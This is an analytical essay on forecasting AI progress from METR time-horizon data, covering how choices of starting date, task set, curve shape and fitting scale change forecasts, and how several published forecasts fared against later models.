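A simpler check is coverage, which tests whether about 80% of outcomes fall inside a rule's 80% intervals. With ten independent forecasts, a rule whose intervals are correct still has a 12% chance that they contain six or fewer outcomes, so only five or fewer would be significant at the 5% level. If the intervals were too narrow and contained only 60% of outcomes on average, this test would detect the problem only 37% of the time. Coverage also doesn't measure usefulness, since a forecaster could reach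 80% by making eight intervals absurdly wide and two absurdly narrow. It needs to be used with a proper score or the average width of the intervals.

### How many new models it takes

Forecasters may disagree about whether time horizons double every seven months or every four. If both rules start from the same point, then after t months their forecasts differ by

t/4 − t/7 = 3t/28 doublings

which is 0.64 doublings after six months and 1.29 after twelve. Suppose that each new model's measured horizon is scattered around the true trend with a standard deviation of one doubling, independently of the others. The average of n models then has a standard error of 1/√n. Separating the two rules by two standard errors takes about ten models released at the six-month point or three at the twelve-month point.

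These numbers are minimums, because even if the four-month rule is right, an average over that many models will be at least two standard errors above the seven-month line only slightly more than half the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the forecaster would need about 20 models at six months or five at twelve months.

The scatter is also unlikely to be independent, because the models share test tasks and often predecessors. If the scatter of any two models has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

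[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

which never falls below ρ, however many models the forecaster adds. The table shows how many models are needed to separate the rules by two standard errors.

| Correlation between models | Six months ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 272 | 3 |
| 0.2 | Impossible | 4 |
| 0.3 | Impossible | 7 |
| 0.4 | Impossible | 46 |

Nobody knows the true correlation, but even a small one makes a six-month test nearly useless. Waiting helps far more than adding models. After 18 months the rules differ by 1.93 doublings, and two models are enough at any correlation in the table.

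Waiting also reduces the effect of a wrong starting point. If forecasters estimate the current level of the trend 0.3 doublings too low, every new model will look 0.3 doublings too good. This error is nearly half of the gap between the rules at six months, but less than a quarter at twelve.

Pooling forecasts made over different distances provides more data, but it also mixes forecasts with different expected loss differences. If the four-month rule is right, its expected advantage in squared error grows from 0.41 at six months to 1.65 at twelve. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that the Diebold–Mariano test can lose power when the average loss difference changes over time, because it treats the change as extra noise. Their corrected version measures the noise around a local average instead of the overall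 one. A local average needs a fairly long series, so an AI forecaster will usually do better to choose one distance in advance, such as twelve months, and score every forecast there.

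## How many growth rules fit the same AI data?

Many defensible growth rules can fit a single set of AI data, such as METR's time-horizon series. To extend the trend, an analyst has to choose a starting date, an edition of the test tasks, which AI models to include, a success rate and a curve. With three options for the date, four for the curve and two for each of the others, there are 96 possible rules. Under nearly all of them, time horizons have grown several-fold a year so far. But their forecasts of when AI will handle month-long tasks can differ by more than a year, and their forecasts of later milestones can differ by much more.

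### Where to start, and on which tasks

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks and 320 minutes on the enlarged set, so reaching a one-month horizon would take about five more doublings. The table extends the trend from that model, using the doubling times METR reported in January 2026.

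| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Month-long tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | August 2028 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | March 2028 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | June 2027 | 89 days | February 2027 |

Changing the starting date changes the forecast by 14 to 17 months, and changing the version of the tasks changes it by up to six months. The long-run doubling time looks unaffected by the new tasks partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used the old estimates for those models in both fits.

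Even with the same doubling time, a forecaster can start from the newest model or from the fitted line. Recent models lie above the line that starts in 2019, so a forecast from the line reaches any given level later than one from the newest model. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that the long-run trend reaches month-long tasks in 2030, well after the July 2028 date in the table.

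Kwa and colleagues said that growth may have accelerated since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this early estimate, a doubling every three to five months, rested on only six data points. Some forecasters chose forecasts between the two trends. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, then raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up.

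Newer data favour the faster rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports on the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. The update puts the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish at about a work week of human work, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Reaching month-long tasks would take two more doublings, which is about seven months at that rate and about 14 at the long-run rate.

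The effect of the new task set is hard to separate from other changes METR made at the same time. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, but it also fitted the new trend to 11 frontier models instead of 17 and switched the software that runs the tests. On the original tasks, the new software raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. METR thinks the software explains only a small share of the overall change.

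### Which models, and how reliable

METR fits its trend to frontier models, which are those that led the field when they came out. This keeps weak or cheap models from lowering the line, but whether a model is included then depends on a noisy estimate. On the original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, with an interval of 48 to 165. Claude Opus 4 came out about a month later with a horizon of 86 minutes and an interval of 44 to 144. A strict rule includes o3 and leaves out Opus 4, although we can't tell from the data which was better.

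A record-holding model's estimate is also usually too high, because lucky errors help models set records. If two equally able models have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the higher estimate will be 0.28 doublings too high on average. With five models, it will be 0.58 too high. The bias doesn't change the slope if it stays constant, but it steepens the trend if METR tests more models each year or if the estimates get noisier. An error of a few tenths of a doubling has little effect on a trend fitted to data since 2019, but more on one fitted only to the last year's models.

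The record is also incomplete. METR warns readers not to treat its page of measurements as a full list of the most capable models, and for a time in 2026 the page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. These were all recent models, which affect the slope most.

The 80% horizon seems to have shrunk as a fraction of the 50% horizon, although METR describes the two trends as very similar. If the fraction were constant, choosing the 80% horizon would delay every forecast without changing the growth rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. The 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon about fivefold. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different editions of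 the test, but someone who cares about reliable performance would see much slower progress in that year.

### Four curves, one record

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) replaced METR's separate stages with one Bayesian model fitted to all the results together. In this model, each task has its own difficulty, which rises on average with the time humans need but varies among tasks of the same length. Each AI has an ability, which is assumed to follow some path over time. Moss tried four paths and calculated when each would reach time horizons of one month and 125 years. Moss connects the 125-year level with the automated coder in the AI Futures timelines model. The table gives the average date and 95% interval for each.

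| Path of ability | Growth of time horizons | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Accelerating | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | Can speed up or slow down | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
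| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The average dates for the three growing paths span 10 months for a month-long horizon and 31 months for a 125-year horizon. The linear path has a constant doubling time of 4.3 months. On the quadratic path, the doubling time averages about 2.4 months as the horizon grows from a month to 125 years.

All four paths fitted the data about equally well. Moss compared them with a leave-one-out score, which sums the log probabilities each fitted model gives to results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and the predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. Moss concludes that the choice of path depends mainly on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

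A clear winner on this score would not have shown which rule forecasts best either, because leaving out results one at a time, like a random holdout, doesn't test extrapolation. The power-law estimates, for example, ruled out slowing growth, but the saturating path, on which growth eventually stops, fitted just as well because it could put the slowdown after the last data point.

Kwa replied that Moss had used only the newer edition of METR's data, which leaves out models from before 2023. METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa expected the older results to count against some of the paths. He guessed that the linear path and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full period best. The objection is reasonable because a longer record usually makes a bend easier to see. Moss refitted all four paths to the combined data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points.

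Including the older models showed a kink in the trend around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which no single smooth curve fit well. Moss thought a line with a break might do better but didn't fit one, and preferred to leave the early models out. Leaving them out also means choosing a starting date, and depending on that date, the same data can support a steady fast trend since 2024 or an accelerating one since 2019.

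METR defends its exponential with similar evidence. It reports that an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-curve because time horizons have shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Such unstable estimates are a good reason not to forecast with an S-curve, but they aren't evidence that growth will continue, since the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential.

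Moss also found that the 80% horizon depends heavily on its definition. Under one definition, it is the task length at which the AI would succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. Under the other, the task is chosen at random from those of that length, which gives a shorter horizon because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's estimates were 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second. On the linear path, using the second definition delays month-long tasks from February 2029 to October 2030. Moss puts the effect on timelines at no more than about a year, which is true of the quadratic path but not the linear one.

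METR staff disputed the low figures. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's stricter estimate was about 5 minutes and METR's was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Careful analysts of the same test results therefore disagreed by a factor of more than ten about an AI's 80% horizon. The statistician suspected that Moss had mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length researchers had only estimated, which would make difficulty look more erratic than it is. Moss thought this was plausible, and withdrew a claim that METR's method uses the first definition.

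### A hyperbola fitted on a different scale

A dispute in 2025 shows how easily a technical detail can decide which curve seems to win. Soon after METR measured GPT-5, an online commentator suggested that time horizons were following a hyperbola,

H = C / (t* − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, t is the date and C sets the scale. At the date t*, the horizon becomes infinite, and q controls how it approaches that date. The idea came from physics, where some quantities grow this way as a material nears a sudden change of state.

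The commentator reported that with q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and that the horizon would become infinite in November 2025. The date was May 2026 with q = 2 and November 2026 with q = 3. The fit kept improving up to q = 40, but the commentator ruled out values above 3, partly because they are unusual in physics and partly because the commentator thought an AI with a month-long horizon should be only a few months from an infinite one.

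The improvement in fit up to q = 40 was a warning sign. If T is the time from the start of the data to t*, the hyperbola is proportional to (1 − t/T)^(−q), which approaches the exponential e^(qt/T) as q and T grow together. So the hyperbolas that fit best were the ones closest to an exponential, yet the exponential itself seemed to fit much worse.

Another commentator read the published code and found the reason. The code fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the squared errors on the raw scale. This put the exponential at a disadvantage, because it had not been fitted to minimize those errors. A fit to logarithms gives a 10% miss the same weight for every model. On the raw scale, a 10% miss on GPT-5's 137 minutes counts over 1,000 times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4's 4 minutes, so the fit depends almost entirely on the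 newest models.

The critic then fitted each curve both ways, using q = 2 for the hyperbola on the raw scale. The table shows the total squared errors.

| Scale used for fitting | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Raw time horizons | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Logarithms | 1.29 | 6.9 |

The original comparison used values of 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. When the critic fitted both curves on the same scale, the exponential fit better whichever scale was used. The first commentator agreed, added a correction at the top of the post, and said the analysis should also have accounted for METR's confidence intervals. All three dates for an infinite horizon have since passed.

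The correction removed the evidence for the hyperbola but did not show that growth was exponential. The critic also tried a double exponential, which looked almost identical over the data but predicted much faster growth. An S-curve the critic tried had a lower error than the exponential and predicted much slower growth. Moss later tested a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date and found that the data hardly changed the date assumed at the start.

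### The points are estimates too

All of these curves are fitted to uncertain estimates, and the estimates for the newest models are the most uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. No task in the set would take a person more than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR had little evidence of what it couldn't do. Lee quotes METR's David Rein insisting that "extremely noisy" should be taken literally, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

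METR also corrected a mistake in March 2026 in how it fitted each AI's success curve. The software penalised steep slopes, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong AI that passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Estimates for weak AIs were too short, so the trend was a little too steep. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

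In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry looked for other choices that could matter as much. The table shows how some of them change the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to them.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | About 8 h 20 min |
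| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is the strangest, because better results on short tasks produce a shorter 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without these failures, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have been a quarter shorter and its 80% horizon nearly twice as long. Such failures may also explain part of the widening gap between the two measures.

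Using one slope for all the models avoids much of this problem. Barry compared the methods by leaving out each family of similar tasks in turn and predicting an AI's results on it. The shared slope did best on both measures of error, and METR's headline method did almost as well.

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops when the public tasks are left out, mostly because of four machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.5's success rates on these four ranged from 0% to 50%, and Opus 4.6's ranged from 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the results are genuine. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%. A handful of tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon of a model near the top of the range.

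Errors in task length are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length, and that researchers' guesses are slightly less accurate. Many of the longest recorded lengths are therefore probably overestimates. To see how this affects the results, Barry added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggests that correcting the errors would shorten METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, but Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

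All the alternatives in the table stay within METR's interval, though the last is barely inside it. Together they lower the estimate by about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at the recent rate. This is a large difference when comparing two models, but it would shift a forecast for month-long tasks no more than the starting date does.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data, using a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI models in their study. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same on METR's chart as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but by their analysis the first is much easier.

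Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of this approach against the shared-slope method by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions did better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the fitted curves were nearly identical. The test left out tasks rather than later AI models, so it is evidence that the approach estimates past horizons better, but it doesn't favour any particular forecast.

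When they plotted the AI models' estimated abilities directly on a suitable scale, the points almost matched METR's time horizons, and were closer to them than their improved horizon estimates were. METR's chart may therefore reflect ability well but time horizons less accurately. Ability and time horizons can bend at different places, so a forecaster who finds a bend also has to say which of them is bending.

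### Errors that change the slope

Most of these errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertain task lengths and for people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

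An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. Kwa's note includes a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR has few measured human times for long tasks. In the January 2026 set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers had estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates doubled the newest models' horizons, correcting them would lengthen the doubling time since 2024 from 89 days to roughly 100, and the doubling time since 2019 from 196 days to about 210. That would weaken the case for a recent acceleration, but growth would still be fast.

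Nothing comparable limits the range of distant forecasts. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth must eventually become superexponential, because an AI that could do any task a person can would have an infinite time horizon. But we can't tell from this argument when superexponential growth would start or how quickly the doubling time would shrink, and there are few data on either. Kwa notes that changing the one number that controls this in the AI Futures timelines model can move its forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

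A better fit to existing data is unlikely to settle the question, because the forecast has to extend about as many doublings as the data covers. The data runs from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 14 doublings. Going from 12 hours to 125 years takes about 14 more, counting a month as 167 working hours.

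## Have changed AI trend rules predicted later models?

Few changed rules for AI trends have been tested on models that the forecaster had not already seen, and the results are mixed. A curve that had growth levelling off proved wrong within weeks. Forecasters who assumed that the faster growth since 2024 would continue have done better. But the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumed each doubling would take less time than the last, predicted longer time horizons than AI models have reached. Several other successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the forecaster changed the rule after seeing the data that the change explains.

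### Separate trends for reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth rules on four measures of AI ability, using an expanding window. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a measure Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives each model five attempts and no outside tools.

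The simplest rule was a single straight line. Another used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem in steps before answering) and one for all other models. A third searched each window for a break and used BIC to decide whether to include it. The remaining five were curves that could bend upward but not downward, so the test did not cover a gradual levelling off.

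Epoch AI scored the forecasts at several distances into the future, having already chosen six months as the main one. It also prepared the data in four ways, since more frequent model releases alone can make a trend seem to speed up. The broad conclusions held in all four.

The two-line rule did best across the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The single line did best on WeirdML V2, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models on that benchmark, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up.

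Epoch AI excluded the later data when fitting the rules, but not when choosing them. By April 2026 the speed-up was easy to see. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scores 130. GPT-5, released within another 14 months, scores 150. Kwa and colleagues had also noted in March 2025 that time horizons seemed to be growing faster from 2024.

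The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. The test's first forecasts start earlier, from June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for time horizons, when nobody could have proposed a separate line for reasoning models. Similarly, in the coin-flip example, the software used only earlier data, but the forecaster already knew to put the break at quarter 7. The rule that estimated the break separately in each window is closer to what a forecaster could have used at the time. It did worse than the two-line rule, so some of the two-line rule's lead may have come from hindsight.

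The forecasts that start in 2025 are better evidence because several reasoning models existed by then, and a forecaster could have fitted a line to them. The general claim that growth sped up also depends less on hindsight than the two-line rule does, because several upward-bending curves with no preset date for the speedup performed well too. But the good performance of both makes the test less useful for choosing a forecast, since a steeper line and an accelerating curve soon diverge. Epoch AI says it cannot precisely determine a growth rate.

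The three measures that showed a speed-up cover many of the same models, and all mostly test programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Companies have aimed much of their recent training at such tasks. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. Epoch AI's separate analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, finds that growth in the best ECI score rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. For METR's time horizons, it finds a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024. Several things changed within a few months of each other, including how much computing power models used to answer questions. A forecaster who credits reasoning for the faster trend could therefore misjudge what would end it, even if they are right about the trend.

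### An S-curve that levelled off too early

Two months before Epoch AI's test, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the growth of time horizons had already begun to slow. They fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 frontier models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which each month adds less than the one before, fell on June 6, 2025.

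The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. But the S-curve has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. The same mismatch made a hyperbola look good in 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not directly comparable and that the fit is in-sample.

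Another of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried a rule that multiplies two growing exponentials, one for a model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. METR's exponential is essentially this rule with no contribution from reasoning, so the larger rule should be able to fit at least as well. But its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, probably because they fitted it to results on individual tasks and then scored it on time horizons.

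This kind of S-curve is at exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls in early June 2025. On the task set used for the fit, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. The curve is nearly straight between those dates and passes close to both points, so it must be near 115 minutes at the inflection point. Its ceiling is twice that, a little under four hours.

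The paper is dated February 9, 2026, but its 15 models do not include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added on December 19, 2025, with a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks. That is above the curve's ceiling, though one noisy estimate would not have been enough to reject the curve. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now estimates at about 12 hours. By then METR had switched to its enlarged task set, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about six hours, which is half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but still just inside its interval. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a work week long, which is far above the ceiling with or without that adjustment.

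Astral Codex Ten lists the paper first among wrong predictions that a trend would flatten. That is a little harsh, because Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They may still be right that past growth stayed exponential because new techniques, such as reasoning, took over as older ones ran out. They also suggest that growth will slow if no new technique arrives. But they said that the data put the inflection point in the past, and later models contradict that.

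### Forecasting Claude Mythos's time horizon

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with benchmark scores but no time horizon from METR. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used those scores to predict a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. This is close to a prospective test, because the forecast treats METR's result, published on May 8, as still to come. The forecast is dated April 7 but mentions a model released on April 8, so Donahue must have edited it after the stated date.

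The forecast estimates one measure of ability from another instead of extending a trend over time. Donahue combined each model's benchmark results into one score, much as the ECI does, and related that score to the logarithm of METR's time horizon for 19 models. A straight line and a quadratic fitted to all 19 gave very different forecasts for Mythos. When Donahue kept only the 14 models from the reasoning era, the two forecasts nearly agreed.

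| Models in the fit | Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | Line | 15.9 hours | 2.8 hours |
| All 19 | Quadratic | 27.1 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 14 from the reasoning era | Line | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 14 from the reasoning era | Quadratic | 16.1 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 13 with the highest scores | Line | 16.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 13 with the highest scores | Quadratic | 14.6 hours | 0.9 hours |

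Donahue also tried four other curves on all 19 models, which gave forecasts from 7.7 to 16.8 hours. The headline figure was therefore one of at least ten, all of which Donahue could see before choosing. The start of the reasoning era is also unclear. Donahue describes the 14 models as those released after o1 in December 2024, but only 12 of the 19 date from that month or later. The count reaches 14 only if it starts with o1-preview in September, and it then includes an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

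Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the same jump in benchmark scores into 2.86 doublings. It applied them to the 12 hours that METR had measured for Opus 4.6 and got 87 hours. Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point, because Donahue's line put Opus 4.6 at only about 9 hours. Applying the line's predicted growth to the measured 12 hours would have given 21 hours instead of 16.

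METR's result could not settle the matter, because METR published the Mythos estimate with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and both 21 and 87 hours are above that limit. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos, which may not be the version whose benchmark scores Donahue used.

The 80% horizon is a better check because it falls well within the range of the tasks. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives it as 4 hours. Donahue's preferred line had predicted 2.7 hours, about a third too low, and the quadratic for the same 14 models was too low by nearly two-thirds. The closest forecast, 4.3 hours, came from the quadratic for all 19 models, which Donahue had set aside because older models distorted it. This shows that restricting a fit to recent models does not always help, even when it makes the fit look much tighter, though a single result can't establish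 that the quadratic was the better rule.

### AI 2027's shrinking doubling time

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its forecast of when AI would automate coding gave substantial weight to a rule in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. This never exceeds 10D, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon is infinite after 40.

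Under this rule, the forecast depends surprisingly little on how capable AI is at the start. Going from a one-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes about 22 months. Starting from just under four minutes, one-sixteenth as long, adds only six months. With a constant four-month doubling time, the lower start would add 16 months.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the rule for this property and argued that it also fit METR's older models poorly. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and corrected their model. They still treated accelerating growth as likely, based on much the same argument about infinite time horizons that Kwa made. In December 2025 they replaced the model with one that initially gave later dates for the automation of coding.

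The scenario matches later results better in some parts than in others. According to Naam, it had AI completing software tasks that take people months by about now. Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's capability index, that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is close to that. METR counts two months of work as 334 hours, so the scenario's task length was at least three doublings too high.

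The scenario's forecast for the speed of research looks slightly too slow. Rodriguez notes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the scenario did not have AI doubling the pace of AI research until early 2027, but METR found a similar speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026. This comparison is looser, because METR measured how fast one company's benchmark scores were rising. Nobody agreed in advance which measure would count, so a defender of the scenario can cite research speed and a critic can cite time horizons.

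Neither result provides much evidence about the 10% rule itself. The table shows three rules that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about one hour in February 2025.

| Rule | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time of 4 months | 38 hours | 304 hours |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 134 hours | 95,000 hours |
| First doubling takes 5 months, each later one 10% less | 36 hours | 1,210 hours |

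The second rule has failed, but the first and third both match the current estimates of roughly 30 to 40 hours. A forecaster could make the shrinking doubling time fit just by starting it at five months instead of four. By November 2027, the predictions of the first and third rules will differ by about two doublings, which should be enough to tell them apart if METR has tasks long enough to measure the difference.

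### Did Anthropic's progress double in speed?

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. The assessment used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which the company's scores had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this judgement at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

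The ratio depends on where the earlier trend ends. Rodriguez describes a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, which is also about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. That new ability is a reason to expect a change then. But if the analysts chose October because the line bends there, the interval is too narrow, because it doesn't account for their search for the date. Anthropic had made a similar calculation for Mythos in April 2026, and Donahue reports that its ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where the break was placed.

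METR checked its result by changing the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models included. Rodriguez reports that nearly every version still showed progress at about twice the old speed. But Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimates varied across these choices by more than the interval suggests.

The newest models provide some nearly out-of-sample evidence. Anthropic had reported a steeper slope in April, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The ratio rose when later models were added, whereas it should have fallen if Mythos had been a one-off jump followed by a return to the old growth rate. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*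 (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

This evidence relies heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, someone could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. A model plotted at the end of its training also appears earlier than it would if plotted at its release, so mixing the two kinds of date would make recent growth look too fast.

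Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-time boost. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that allowing for this reduces the ratio to about 1.4. Anthropic's own figures give some support to the idea of a one-time boost. Mythos scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier AECI trend, but the next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only one point above it. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos, though, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving.

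The baseline may also be too low. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like a speed-up. The change is smaller when measured against other companies' models, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. Rodriguez says the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

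Combining companies with different growth rates can bend the combined trend upward even if no company has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. METR avoids this problem by following one company, but the problem returns if a forecaster applies its result to the whole industry.

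METR had evidence beyond the line that makes the finding more credible. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Interviews with staff were consistent with this explanation. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them up to 12 times as productive, because people answered quickly and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the full case is. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

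Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the analysts adjusted their choices until they found acceleration, although Anthropic's earlier reports had suggested where they might find it.

Scores from future models could show whether METR's estimate or Ord's is more accurate. Anthropic put its earlier trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, the company's best score would rise by 26 points over the next year, and at 1.4 times by 19. That seven-point gap is slightly larger than the amount by which Mythos exceeded the old trend. After six months the gap would be only about half as large, and one unusual model could hide it.

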